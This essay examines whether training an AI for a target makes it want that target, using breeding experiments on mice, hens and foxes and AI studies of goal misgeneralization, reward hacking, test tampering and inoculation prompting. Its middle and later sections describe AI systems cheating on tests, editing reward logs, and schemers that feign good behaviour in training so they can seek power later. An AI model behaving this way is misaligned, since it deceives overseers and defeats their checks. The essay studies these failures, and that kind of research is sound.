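Suppose trait 1 is running, in thousands of turns a day, and trait 2 is body mass, in grams. The genetic variances are 1 and 4, and the covariance is −0.4, so the genes that make mice run more also tend to make them lighter. The breeder favours running with a gradient of 0.3, which means an extra thousand turns raises a mouse's expected number of offspring by 30 percent of the average. She ignores mass, so β₂ is 0. Each generation, running rises by 1 × 0.3 = 0.3, or 300 turns, and mass changes by −0.4 × 0.3 = −0.12 grams. If nothing else changes, after ten generations her mice run 3,000 more turns a day and weigh 1.2 grams less.

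She could stop this with little loss in running, but only if she noticed that the mice were shrinking. If she also favoured heavier mice with a gradient of 0.03, mass would change by −0.12 + 4 × 0.03 = 0, and running would still rise by 288 turns per generation.

Garland's mice did become smaller. Khan and colleagues were surprised to find a significant difference in all ten of the body-size comparisons they collected. They suspect the cause is a stress hormone that slows growth and is more abundant in the selected mice. The selected mice also build smaller nests and attack crickets more, though they are no more aggressive towards one another. Selection for running altered at least one other drive as well, since Thompson et al. (2018) report in *High runner mice have reduced incentive salience for a sweet taste reward* that the selected mice are less drawn to sweet tastes.

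Some correlated responses are predictable. In 1998 Swallow and colleagues made three predictions from other people's breeding experiments. Mice bred to build small nests had run more on wheels and had more of a certain type of cell in the brain's body clock, so the team expected their runners to build smaller nests and have more of these cells. Mice bred for activity in an unfamiliar open arena had not run more on wheels, so the team expected the runners to be no more active there. They were right about the nests and the arena and wrong about the cells.

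Whitehead and colleagues tested a fourth expectation, that mice bred to spend so much energy would raise fewer young. They kept 100 pairs together for life and found no significant difference in the number of pups weaned, although these pairs had no running wheels.

### Hens chosen singly and by the cage

Selecting hens for a trait can even reduce that trait. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, an article that draws lessons for scientific careers from poultry breeding, explains that the most productive hens in a coop are also the most aggressive. They peck and cannibalise the others, so a farmer who breeds from the best layers may end up with fewer eggs.

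Suppose nine hens share a cage, and each lays 200 eggs a year if all are peaceful. A bully lays 20 more by taking the best food, but each of her eight cage mates lays 10 fewer as a result.

| Cage | Eggs from a bully | Eggs from a peaceful hen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine peaceful hens | none present | 200 | 1,800 |
| One bully, eight peaceful hens | 220 | 190 | 1,740 |
| Nine bullies | 140 | none present | 1,260 |

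A breeder who picks the hen that lays the most eggs in a mixed cage picks the bully, and if she keeps doing this, her flock ends up laying 30 percent fewer eggs. If she compares the egg totals of whole cages instead, she picks a peaceful cage. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* explains that geneticists call a hen's influence on her own laying a direct effect and her influence on her cage mates an associative effect. Selecting hens by their own egg counts favours good direct effects, however much harm the hens do to others.

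In an experiment that began in 1982, the geneticist William Muir housed the daughters of each cockerel together and kept or rejected the whole family according to how the group did. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir 1996) reports that 68 percent of the hens in the second generation died within a year. By the sixth generation, 8.8 percent did, about the same as in unselected hens that lived alone and had no cage mates to peck them. Eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237.

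Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. Average survival rose from 169 days to 348, while the chance that a living hen laid on a given day rose from 52 to 68 percent. The longer lives alone would have raised output to about 181 eggs per hen (348 × 0.52), and the higher laying rate alone to about 115 (169 × 0.68).

Muir compared these hens with an unselected line, not with hens bred from the best individual layers, so the contrast with individual selection has to come from other studies. *The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress* reports that more than 20 years of selection in one commercial strain raised egg production but also increased deaths from pecking and related injuries about tenfold among hens with untrimmed beaks. The breeders had not aimed for this increase in aggression. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve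 welfare*, a review of such experiments, describes cleaner comparisons in other species, one on the population size of flour beetles and another on the leaf area of a small plant. In both, selecting groups changed the trait and selecting individuals did not.

On the trait reading, the breeder who chose the bullies got what she selected for, which was hens that lay more eggs than their cage mates. But she had said beforehand that she wanted eggs. When someone has named the target in advance, "select for X, get X" can be false because the measure was wrong, even if the animals respond perfectly to that measure.

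Muir recorded deaths and eggs, so we can learn less from the experiment about what the surviving hens wanted. Fewer deaths could mean that the hens had less desire to peck, or that they had become better at avoiding or tolerating one another.

### Foxes that like people

The Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev started breeding silver foxes for tameness in Novosibirsk in 1959. Lyudmila Trut, who later ran the programme, described it in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). Belyaev began with 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. An experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it, and repeated the test as the pup grew. The least tame foxes fled or bit, while the tamest, which Trut called the elite, whimpered for attention and licked people's hands like dogs. In most years, about 5 percent of the males and 20 percent of the females were tame enough to breed.

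The elite made up 18 percent of the pups in the tenth generation, 35 percent in the twentieth, and 70 to 80 percent by the time Trut wrote. These foxes seem to have become fond of people as well as less afraid of them, since a fox that only tolerated handling would have no reason to whimper when someone walked past. The whimpering is better evidence about desire than the number of hens that died, although the keepers were still watching for the kind of behaviour they bred for.

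Much of the programme's fame comes from the white patches, floppy ears and curly tails that some of the tame foxes had, as many domestic animals do. Belyaev thought that selection for tameness alone had produced these traits. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2020) disputed this in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. They traced the foxes back to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the nineteenth century, and found evidence of white patches and friendly foxes there decades before Belyaev began. They also argued that few domestic species show the whole set of traits.

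Trut's own figures support some of this caution. White patches appeared in about 12 percent of the tame population and under 1 percent of other farmed foxes. But floppy ears were almost as common in the other foxes (0.17 percent) as in the tame ones (0.23 percent).

The criticism does not undermine the main result, which is that tame behaviour spread under selection for it. But because Belyaev's first foxes descended from many generations of captive animals, the experiment does not show that breeders can turn a wild fox into a friendly one in a few decades.

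### Breeding for friendliness

Paul Christiano used breeding to answer Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano considers natural selection a fairly weak analogy for AI training, mainly because developers can shape a system deliberately, and animal breeding a better one. Christiano thinks people bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite probably have both qualities, at least across the range of abilities that people have now. Christiano also thinks that if the smartest of the friendly people carefully ran the breeding programme at every stage, it might keep working until their descendants were far beyond present human ability.

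The fox results are encouraging for the first part of this argument, and Muir's hens show how fast harmful behaviour can decline when breeders measure the right thing. Neither programme provides much evidence about the second part, because nobody was breeding for intelligence.

Christiano expects the method to break down eventually. One reply is that this may happen as soon as the animals are cleverer than their breeders. Breeders judge friendliness by behaviour. A fox doesn't know that its behaviour in the test decides whether it will have cubs, but a person would know, and someone who wanted children but cared nothing for other people could pass by acting friendly. Christiano's plan has a partial safeguard, since the judges in each generation would be nearly as clever as the people they judged. But they would have to catch nearly everyone who was pretending in every generation, or the skill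 of acting friendly would spread along with friendliness.

Other critics point to traits that nobody is measuring. Selection made tigers hard for their prey to see, but deer and antelope do not easily tell orange from green, so being bright orange does tigers little harm. Dog breeders who wanted flat faces got pugs that struggle to breathe, even though the breeders knew dogs well. AI developers know much less about what they are starting from. In terms of Lande's equation, they have no complete list of traits, and they can't hold a trait steady if they don't know it exists.

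A third reply is that breeding leaves out the late jump in what people could do, when inventions such as contraception gave them new ways to satisfy old drives. An AI that has only answered questions might likewise gain the power to do almost anything it wants. Breeders could not easily test in advance how a man would behave after such a jump. Giving him a little more authority each year would never show how he would behave with total authority, and if they pretended to make him emperor, he would probably realize they were pretending.

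The three breeding programmes offer little evidence on this last point, because researchers mostly tested the animals in the setting they were selected in or a similar one. When researchers changed the setting, the results were mixed. Garland's mice were more active than the controls in their home cages without a wheel, but not in an unfamiliar arena, and they would do little work to earn a short run. These changes in setting are small compared with the invention of contraception, and mice cannot redesign their surroundings to suit themselves. Christiano's breeders could reasonably expect friendly behaviour in situations similar to their tests. But they would need to know what their friendly people liked about being friendly to predict what those people would do with much greater power.

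## What an AI's training target is, and what theory says it will want

Like the hen breeder, an AI developer has a goal in mind before she starts, and has to measure it with something that may not quite match it. So in the claim that training an AI for X produces an AI that wants X, X could mean the score, the rewarded behaviour or the intended goal.

### Painting a barn

The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book imagines an AI trained to paint a barn red, in a passage that Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, quotes in full. In this example, the AI might end up liking smooth arm movements, approving looks from the owner or bright colours, and most likely a mixture of many such things. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, but they could lead a much cleverer AI to do very different things.

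Suppose the score comes from a camera that measures how much of the barn is red, but the owner wants a barn that looks good and keeps out the rain.

- If the AI wants a high score, it will paint only while painting is the easiest way to raise the camera's reading. Holding red plastic in front of the lens might be easier.
- If the AI wants to do what earned high scores, it will ignore the lens and paint. But it might paint over rotten boards, or carry on after the owner has decided that she prefers green.
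- If the AI wants what the owner hoped it would want, it will tell her about the rotten boards.

Someone could truthfully say "we trained for X and got X" about an AI that covers the lens or one that paints over the rot, though neither would please the owner.

The trait reading of evolution is about traits, which correspond to rewarded behaviour in AI training. Even if it is right, it cannot show that developers will get the AI they intend, because nobody intended anything in human evolution. It could still be mildly good news, because an AI that only wanted to go on doing what it did in training would be safer than one that wanted a high score by any means, provided that its setting stayed much the same. In a new setting, the owner would need to know which description of its past behaviour the AI was following. An AI trained to paint barns red, for example, might have learned to paint barns,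 to make things red or to please its owner, and all three fit what it did in training. The same ambiguity arises in real systems. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that an agent trained to seek a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

An AI that learned the intended goal would reassure its developer, but it might not reassure anyone else. Harms argues that if slaveholders had trained an AI on their own approval, it would have learned to argue for slavery, a result that might well have delighted them.

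In *The Standard Analogy*, the optimist agrees that a developer who presses a button to reward her AI whenever it behaves well would be foolish to assume that it will become good, since it might come to value the button presses. But she thinks people can predict what some training targets and methods will produce. The pessimist thinks evolution shows how badly such predictions go. Whether evolution shows this depends partly on which step of AI development it resembles.

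### What evolution corresponds to

The argument from evolution treats the ancestral environment as the training conditions and modern life as the changed setting. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks this is the wrong match. Natural selection changes genes, and genes specify roughly how a brain is laid out and how it learns. The brain then does its own learning. Pope assumes conservatively that a brain makes two updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

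2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

Selection takes one small step in the time each brain takes more than a billion steps. On this view, selection is like designing a learning algorithm, and growing up is like a training run.

This changes what the ice cream example shows. People who like ice cream mostly ate it as children, found it rewarding, and learned to want more. They did not grow up on the savannah and first encounter it as adults. Pope argues that ancestral and modern people are two training runs on different data, so a difference between them does not show how one trained system behaves when its setting changes.

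Pope is right about ice cream, but some changes do reach people as adults. Many women who were already adults when the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960 took it, so their environment changed after their childhood learning was complete. Their desires continued without the usual result, pregnancy. This doesn't show that they abandoned something their brains had been trained to pursue, because their brains had never rewarded them for fitness as such.

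Pope draws a further conclusion about the sudden jump in ability that Soares expects. For most animals, nearly everything a generation learns disappears when it dies. If human culture saved even one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned, it would still have accumulated knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as genes did. Human abilities took off because culture got round this enormous waste. AI developers do not throw away a billion steps of learning for every step they keep, so Pope sees no similar waste for an AI to escape. (He thinks rapid progress could still come from AI systems that help with AI research.)

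Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) point out in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that selection can affect a person's motives only through the genome, which contains nothing the person learns in life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network that produces an AI's behaviour. They think a better comparison than evolution is a child who grows up where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral, and who will very probably come to think so too, and they write that in this case "You do get what you train for."

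The child's opinion is predictable, but she might condemn moneylenders because she thinks they harm the poor or because her neighbours approve when she does. A child who condemned them for approval would soon change her mind if she moved to a city of bankers. The closer analogy has the same problem as the barn, although upbringing does produce many adults who keep their principles when they move.

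*The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that selection may have been unable to produce a brain that cares only about fitness. Such a brain is possible, but perhaps no genome of reasonable size could reliably build one in every environment. If so, selection's failure to produce one is little evidence about what happens when a network is trained directly. It would be a reason to doubt that developers could determine an AI's goals by choosing only its architecture and learning settings, but nobody is trying to do that.

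Steven Byrnes agrees that learning within a lifetime is the closer match, but doesn't find this more reassuring. He imagines a designer called Ev, who created humans on the savannah 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high inclusive fitness. Ev gives them a powerful learning algorithm and some innate drives. She makes injuries painful so that people will avoid them, and puts a sweetness detector on the tongue so that they will eat well. She watches her first humans, adjusts the design, and then leaves them on their own.

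Today they drink cola, refuse to walk under ladders and explore imaginary worlds from their bedrooms. Some dislike the hunger that Ev gave them and take Ozempic to reduce it. Although Ev had a sensible reason for every drive, Byrnes thinks she would have struggled to foresee any of this in detail.

In Byrnes's comparison, Ev stands for the programmers and adult humans stand for AI systems that act on their own and invent things. Ev hoped for something, so the story has an intended goal, which real evolution lacks. Byrnes offers the comparison only for the kind of AI he expects, one that learns from built-in drives somewhat as a brain does. Today's language models begin by imitating an enormous amount of human writing, and Ev's humans had nothing like that.

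### What developers can do that evolution could not

The philosopher William MacAskill, in a review of the book, thinks evolution is a poor guide to how hard the problem is because developers can watch and correct the AIs they train. Evolution had no aim of producing creatures that would pursue fitness in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas developers will be trying to build AIs that keep their intended goals in unfamiliar settings. They can observe an AI in many settings, including ones chosen to bring out its worst behaviour. They can also shape a single mind in detail and use interpretability tools to examine part of its inner workings. And they can train against a desire for power, which evolution often favoured.

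Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, replied that MacAskill had criticised only one premise of a longer argument. On his reading, the book uses evolution to show that even a single training run has a complicated effect on what a system wants. The book adds that some of these complications are hard to notice and repair, and that some may appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built other AIs. MacAskill's list would be relevant to how well developers can notice and repair problems, but would not refute the point about a single run. One critic answered that the book never clearly separates a single run from the whole process of development, in which people inspect the results and try again.

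Gillen's version is the stronger argument, but it makes evolution less important. Human history provides no evidence about how well interpretability tools will work. In *Max Harms's Shortform*, Harms accepts MacAskill's basic distinction and attributes much of their disagreement to different expectations about how incompetent people will be.

A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog had a longer exchange with Harms. The blogger put the chance that ordinary training would avoid a catastrophic mismatch at about 70 percent, and compared such training to feeding a rat for one behaviour and shocking it for another. In response to the barn passage, he listed five differences between evolution and AI training. Harms first pointed out that the passage does not mention evolution, then answered each one:

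| Bentham's Bulldog | Harms |
|---|---|
| Developers will train AI in many settings, whereas evolution never prepared people for birth control. | This gives some hope, but developers would have to prepare it for technologies that nobody has invented. |
| Evolution worked through drives such as lust, and AI has no obvious equivalent. | Its equivalents include being polite, refusing to reproduce song lyrics and telling people what they want to hear. |
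| Evolution cannot carry out a long-term plan. | Neither can reinforcement learning, though the people who run it can. |
| Evolution never selected for a belief that fitness matters. | Reward also acts on behaviour and does not directly select beliefs. |
| AI systems behave better in training than animals do by the standard of fitness. | Animals live in much messier surroundings, and a high score in training may not be what we want. |

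The blogger's best point is about training in many settings, because a well-chosen setting can distinguish drives that look the same everywhere else. For example, an owner who asks for a green barn will learn whether her AI likes red. Harms replies by describing a limit to this. He imagines someone who has uploaded their mind to a computer and edited it to want only to do accounting. Almost nothing in a language model's training concerns how to treat such a person, just as nothing in our ancestors' lives concerned condoms.

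Good behaviour in training is weaker evidence, since every AI in the barn example would show it. The blogger explained that his point about beliefs referred to people who check an AI during training, much as breeders choose their animals. Such checking makes training different from evolution, but how different depends on what those people can detect.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, from January 2026, argues that comparisons between evolution and AI training are out of date. Most wars have fewer than a million casualties, which is useful for guessing the toll of a future war. But it would be absurd to estimate casualties in Ukraine that way when there is direct evidence about that war. Similarly, evolution may have been worth consulting about AI in 2005, but researchers have since trained many systems and observed how they behave in new settings, and even poor evidence of this kind is better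 than an analogy.

One commenter replied that the argument does not need evolution. A developer who adjusts a very complicated system until it scores well cannot tell from the score how the system achieves it, so she cannot safely infer what it will do in other situations without studying it further. Evolution is perhaps the most vivid example of this.

Some people still find the analogy useful for prediction. For example, bacteria that resist an antibiotic tend to lose out to ordinary bacteria when there is no antibiotic, and similarly, networks trained to withstand misleading inputs generally do worse overall. A sceptic answered that it is much easier to find such parallels afterwards than to predict a result from evolution. The trait reading was also easier to apply afterwards than to use for prediction.

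### What a reward does to a network

Early writing on AI safety often assumed that a system trained by rewards would try to get as much reward as possible. In 2022 the researcher Alex Turner challenged this assumption in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner argued that reward is something the training procedure uses to change a network, and that the network need not represent reward, let alone want it.

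Turner describes reward as a chisel that carves patterns into the network. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quote the example of a robot that might contain a pattern amounting to "if there is trash in the middle of my view, grab it". When grabbing trash earns a reward, training strengthens whatever produced the grab.

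A simplified barn painter shows how this works. Suppose that two pulls affect whether it paints. One is towards red surfaces, with strength *a*, and the other is towards the owner's approval, with strength *b*. The probability that it paints is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b))

It gets a reward of 1 if it paints and 0 otherwise. The simplest form of reinforcement learning, with a step size of 1, then raises both *a* and *b* by P(1 − P) on average. If both start at 0, P is 0.5, so each rises by 0.25 and P becomes 0.62. After the next step P is about 0.73. Training strengthens both pulls equally, because both favoured painting every time.

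Suppose training stops when P reaches 0.99. The owner then decides that she likes bare wood, so the pull towards approval now counts against painting, and *a* + *b* becomes *a* − *b*. If the two pulls are equal, the AI paints with probability 0.5. If *b* had started at 1 and *a* at 0, *b* would still be larger by 1, and the probability would be 0.27. If *a* had started larger by 1, it would be 0.73. All three AIs painted with probability 0.99 when training stopped, and they differ later because *a* and *b* had different starting values.

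This supports Turner's claim that reward can shape a system that does not want reward, but it does not rule out an AI that wants reward. If the network had started with a pull towards the camera's reading, training would have strengthened that as well.

### Motives that lead to their own selection

Mallen and Shlegeris give a more general way to compare such pulls. They call any computation that influences an AI's actions a cognitive pattern, and define a motivation as a pattern that favours actions the AI expects to lead to some outcome. Training gives more influence to patterns that produce high-scoring actions. To judge whether a motivation is likely to survive, they diagram the causes and effects in training and ask whether an AI with that motivation would act in ways that preserve it.

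Their example is a coding AI whose reward depends partly on how many automatic tests its programs pass. Suppose that 100 tasks earn one point each, and that in five of them the tests are faulty, so that only a wrong program can pass. With these invented numbers, some possible motives compare as follows:

| What the AI wants | Points in training | What it might do once in use |
|---|---|---|
| High reward | 100 | Whatever it thinks would earn reward |
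| To be in use later, so that it can make paperclips | 100 | Try to gain power |
| To pass tests and impress graders | 100 | Much the same as before, or something odd |
| To write the programs its developer wants | 95 | Write them |

They use "fitness-seeker" for an AI that wants reward or something else close to being selected. It resembles Yudkowsky's imaginary creature that eats only because eating helps it reproduce. A schemer, such as the paperclip maker, wants something that it can achieve if it is selected. Similarly, a king might dislike children but have several so that his dynasty lasts. A kludge is a collection of narrower wants that together earn an AI a high score. Human drives are a kludge by this definition.

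In the idealized case, all three kinds of motive do equally well in training, while an AI with the intended goal does worse because it loses points whenever the scoring is faulty. This makes the barn owner's worry more definite, since training may work against the goal she intended rather than merely fail to favour it. Mallen and Shlegeris expect the problem to grow as developers train AI on tasks that are harder to grade. They do not conclude that the intended goal is hopeless, since an AI can end up with motives that score below the maximum.

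Whether training strengthens a motive can also depend on what the AI is able to do. Suppose an AI wants a high number in the log file where the developers record its reward. As long as it can raise that number only by passing tests, training strengthens this desire. Once it learns to edit the file, it may do that instead of passing tests. The edit doesn't change the reward that training uses, so the desire could lose influence as the AI becomes more capable.

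In a 2026 follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen explains why we should distinguish motives that produce the same behaviour. Many AI systems cheat on tests. A more capable version of a system that cheats because it wants reward might find new and drastic ways to get it, while a system that cheats because of a few habits that training happened to reward is less likely to come up with an unprecedented plan. Mallen makes the same point about people, who differ in how much they want status, novelty or children, and so lead different lives.

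### Choosing among motives that fit equally well

The developer now needs something besides the score to judge which motive she has probably created. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian reasoning, in which a person starts with some odds and adjusts them for evidence. They call the starting considerations "implicit priors".

Suppose she begins with the probabilities in the first column below. Training leaves the weights of the three high-scoring motives unchanged and multiplies the weight of the intended goal by 0.5 if the pressure is mild, or by 0.05 if it is strong. She then rescales each column to add up to 100 percent.

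| Motive | At the start | Mild pressure | Strong pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | 60% | 43% | 7% |
| Kludge | 25% | 36% | 58% |
| Fitness-seeker | 10% | 14% | 23% |
| Schemer | 5% | 7% | 12% |

With these made-up numbers, stronger pressure makes the intended goal much less likely but leaves the odds among the other goals at 5 to 2 to 1. As with the man and his thousand meals, she has to get those odds from something other than the scores.

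An AI's earlier training may affect what it ends up wanting. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about helpful people before they receive any reward, and many finish training without having tried some of the cheats that would have earned more. *The Standard Analogy* relies heavily on this. Its optimist notes that developers often penalise a model for drifting too far from what it learned by imitation, which discourages strange new ways of getting approval. In the barn painter example, this would give the better pull a head start. But Mallen and Shlegeris expect imitation to matter less as reward-based training increases.

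Simplicity might favour a fitness-seeker or a schemer, since one broad goal can guide an AI everywhere, while a kludge needs many parts. Speed favours a kludge, because an AI with ready-made habits does not have to work out what would earn reward. Speed also favours a fitness-seeker over a schemer, which has to keep track of why it is seeking reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) suggests that this extra reasoning might disappear if it never affects what the AI does in training. It also warns against assuming that the resulting fitness-seeker would want reward in particular. An AI that wanted to be in use, or wanted each action to earn reinforcement, would be about as simple.

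Another argument is that there are vastly more possible schemers, because almost any long-term goal would give an AI a reason to do well in training. This count proves little on its own, because the result depends on which of the possible AIs training tends to find. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* gives the example of computer programs that do a certain kind of arithmetic. Countless programs get it right for every number up to a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) and then go wrong, but the shortest program that works up to a googol would probably work beyond it too. Nobody knows nearly as much about which motives training tends to find in an AI as about how short programs behave.

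The variety of training settings also affects what an AI will want. An AI with a kludge of habits does badly on tasks those habits do not cover, and training then strengthens any broader motive that can handle them. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to the way language models learn general patterns instead of memorising each text. However, if developers calculate reward in only a handful of ways, a handful of habits may be enough. Variety therefore helps rule out narrow wants such as a liking for red, but by itself it may favour an AI that wants reward over one that wants what its developer intended.

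Optimists answer that developers can give much more detailed feedback than evolution did. Evolution in effect selected only for the number of gene copies, while developers can specify the right response to billions of inputs. This narrows down what an AI does on similar inputs and makes accidental drives, like the human taste for sugar, less likely. It is less useful for distinguishing between motives that would produce the same responses to all of those inputs. Pessimists reply that it is unsurprising that a chatbot seems helpful, since its developers trained it to seem good to them.

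All of this assumes that selection is the main influence on what an AI wants. Mallen and Shlegeris mention another possibility, that the order of events matters a great deal. An AI that developers catch cheating early may never try that cheat again, even if a subtler version would have worked. In the follow-up, Mallen gives more weight to reflection, which might be the main source of an AI's motives, and to culture, which explains a huge amount of what people want. AI systems that share memories and learn while in use might change one another's goals after training ends.

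Developers can also look for a situation in which different motives would lead an AI to act differently. Redwood Research describes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer an AI control of its own reward in a sealed-off environment. An AI that cares only about its current reward should set it to the maximum, even if the developers will then never release it. But the AI might not believe the offer, and if developers trained it to pass such tests, it might only learn to distrust them. An AI that wanted above all to be in use and one with the intended goal would both refuse the reward, so the test would not distinguish between them.

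## What AI systems trained on a known target went on to do

Researchers have often distinguished between an AI system's possible motives by training it on one kind of task and then changing the task. They know what the system was scored on because they chose it, and they can train a second system that differs from the first in only one respect. Nobody can rerun human evolution with a few sweet foods that contain no calories, but a researcher can make a similar change to a video game.

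### The coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, a player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play it by giving it 10 points for touching the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the network still dodged the enemies competently, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

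The score matched the researchers' goal, since they wanted an agent that sought coins and only coins earned points. But in training, running right also led to the coins, so it earned just as many points, and it was probably easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues make the comparison with human evolution themselves.

Training rewarded touching coins and reaching walls as well as running right, so a supporter of the trait reading can't just reply that it rewarded running right and produced an agent that runs right. To find out whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end, the researchers let it pass through. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The system also had a critic, a part that learned to predict how many points were coming. Its predictions were highest beside the wall, and a coin made no clear difference to them. So the two parts had learned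 to respond to different things, and neither was responding to the coin.

*CoinRun* (2023) describes a later run in which the agent touched the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The coin often lay in the agent's path, and the small difference may mean only that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by putting the coin in a random place in 2 percent of the training levels. If an agent that ignored the coin still touched it by accident in 55 percent of those levels, it would miss the points in 0.02 × 0.45, or about 0.9 percent, of all its training levels. A loss of that size was enough to change much of what the agent learned. In an independent replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the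 level went on to find coins anywhere in the level, as the researchers intended.

The same remedy worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. It kept relying on the corner until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area during training.

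The researchers' closest parallel to the human taste for sugar is a game with keys and chests. Opening a chest earns points and uses up a key, while collecting a key earns nothing. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. The researchers then reversed the proportions, so that half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before it opened the last chest. Keys had been scarce in training, as sugar was for our ancestors, and the agent kept seeking them when they were plentiful.

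These agents had learned nothing except their games, so language models, which learn from human writing first, might generalise quite differently.

### Cheating learned from honest answers

Developers often train language models to write programs, and score each program by whether it passes tests. A model can earn a high score by writing a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Wang (2026) studied it in a simple environment called Countdown-Code, where a model can either solve a mathematical problem or tamper with the test that checks its answer. Because the true answer is easy to verify, Wang could measure separately how often a model passed and how often it was right. Models learned to cheat even when only a small fraction of the examples they imitated contained cheating.

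An obvious remedy is to remove every example of cheating. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) tested whether this is enough. (Turner is the researcher who compared reward to a chisel.) The experiment used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and had four steps.

1. They gave the model programming problems, each with some tests, one of which was wrong. An instruction told it to pass the tests even if it had to cheat. It cheated in 28 percent of its answers.
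2. They drew ten answers to each problem and kept only honest ones. After they had checked the results partly by hand, they had 146 examples.
3. They removed the instruction to cheat, and trained the model to give these honest answers to the plain problems.
4. They tested the model on new problems of exactly the same kind.

The model cheated significantly more often after training than before. When the researchers left the instruction in place during training, its cheating decreased, as one would expect.

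They attribute this to the examples containing the model's reasoning as well as its answers. Half of the 146 examples mentioned the tests, 32 percent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 percent noted that one was wrong. In one example, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the numbers 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a special rule to satisfy the test, then wrote a correct program instead. Training on this example reinforced writing correct programs, but also the habit of considering special rules.

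Breeders would call this a correlated response. The researchers selected for honest answers, and thoughts about passing tests came with them, as short antennae came with pale wings. One reader of the study made a similar distinction. In CoinRun, running right earned the points, but the thoughts about cheating did not help produce the honest answers that the researchers kept.

The researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same examples to check whether some of the effect came from patterns that only GPT-4o-mini would pick up from its own writing. GPT-4o cheated more after this training than before. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated a lot, cheated less. But all of them cheated more than they did after training with the instruction left in place, so the effect was not limited to GPT-4o-mini.

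The researchers did not train a model on the answers without the reasoning, which would be the most direct test of their explanation. They also studied only one kind of task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. The experiment does show that training a model by rewarding only good answers can still make it give bad answers more often.

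### The same answers under different instructions

If removing an instruction can turn honest examples into training for cheating, adding one might make cheating examples less harmful to train on. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested this in four settings in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They trained models on examples that combined a useful skill with a bad habit, with an added instruction that asked for the habit, and then tested the models without the instruction.

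| Useful skill | Bad habit in the examples | Instruction added in training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | Passing only the test shown | Write code that works only on that test |
| Rating restaurant reviews | Giving high ratings to any review that mentions ambience | Rate those reviews higher |
| Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with the user | Treat the user's answer as correct |
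| Writing persuasive replies | Insulting people | Write a mean reply |

In all four settings, suitable instructions reduced the bad habit, and the models kept most of the skill. In the programming case, every example answer was a cheat, and a model trained on these answers with no added instruction learned to cheat. With two of the four instructions tested, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. It seems to have learned from the cheats how to write Python and follow instructions. Irrelevant instructions, such as one forbidding C#, worked much less well, so the improvement did not come merely from changing the prompt.

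*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) offers a mathematical account of why this works. Training changes a model only as far as it must to make the example answers likely, and a suitable instruction makes them likely already. Suppose a model would write a certain cheating program with probability 0.02 if given only the problem, and with probability 0.5 if asked to cheat. Training aims to raise this to 0.9. We can measure the change required by the logarithm of the ratio:

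Without the instruction: ln(0.9 ÷ 0.02) ≈ 3.81

With the instruction: ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.59

With the instruction, training has only about 15 percent as much left to do, so it is less likely to make cheating part of the model's general behaviour.

This account implies that an instruction should work better if it makes the untrained model misbehave more. Wichers and colleagues tested this by measuring, for each instruction, how much the untrained model misbehaved and how well the instruction worked. The correlations were 0.57 for cheating by the model Mixtral, 0.57 for agreeing with the user, 0.69 for insults and 0.90 for restaurant reviews, so the first measurement accounts for between about a third and four-fifths of the variation in the second. Misbehavior in the untrained model was no help as a guide with the other programming model, which did not cheat more under any of the instructions.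 *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes a similar difficulty, which is that models often refuse to misbehave when asked. The researchers had to try ten rewordings before they settled on asking the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

The method is also sensitive to wording. Telling a model to "behave as if" the user's answer was correct worked far better than telling it to "respond as if" it was. Early experiments by Wichers and colleagues suggest that the protection weakens with longer training. They tested the method only on models trained to imitate fixed examples. A developer also has to know which bad habit to name.

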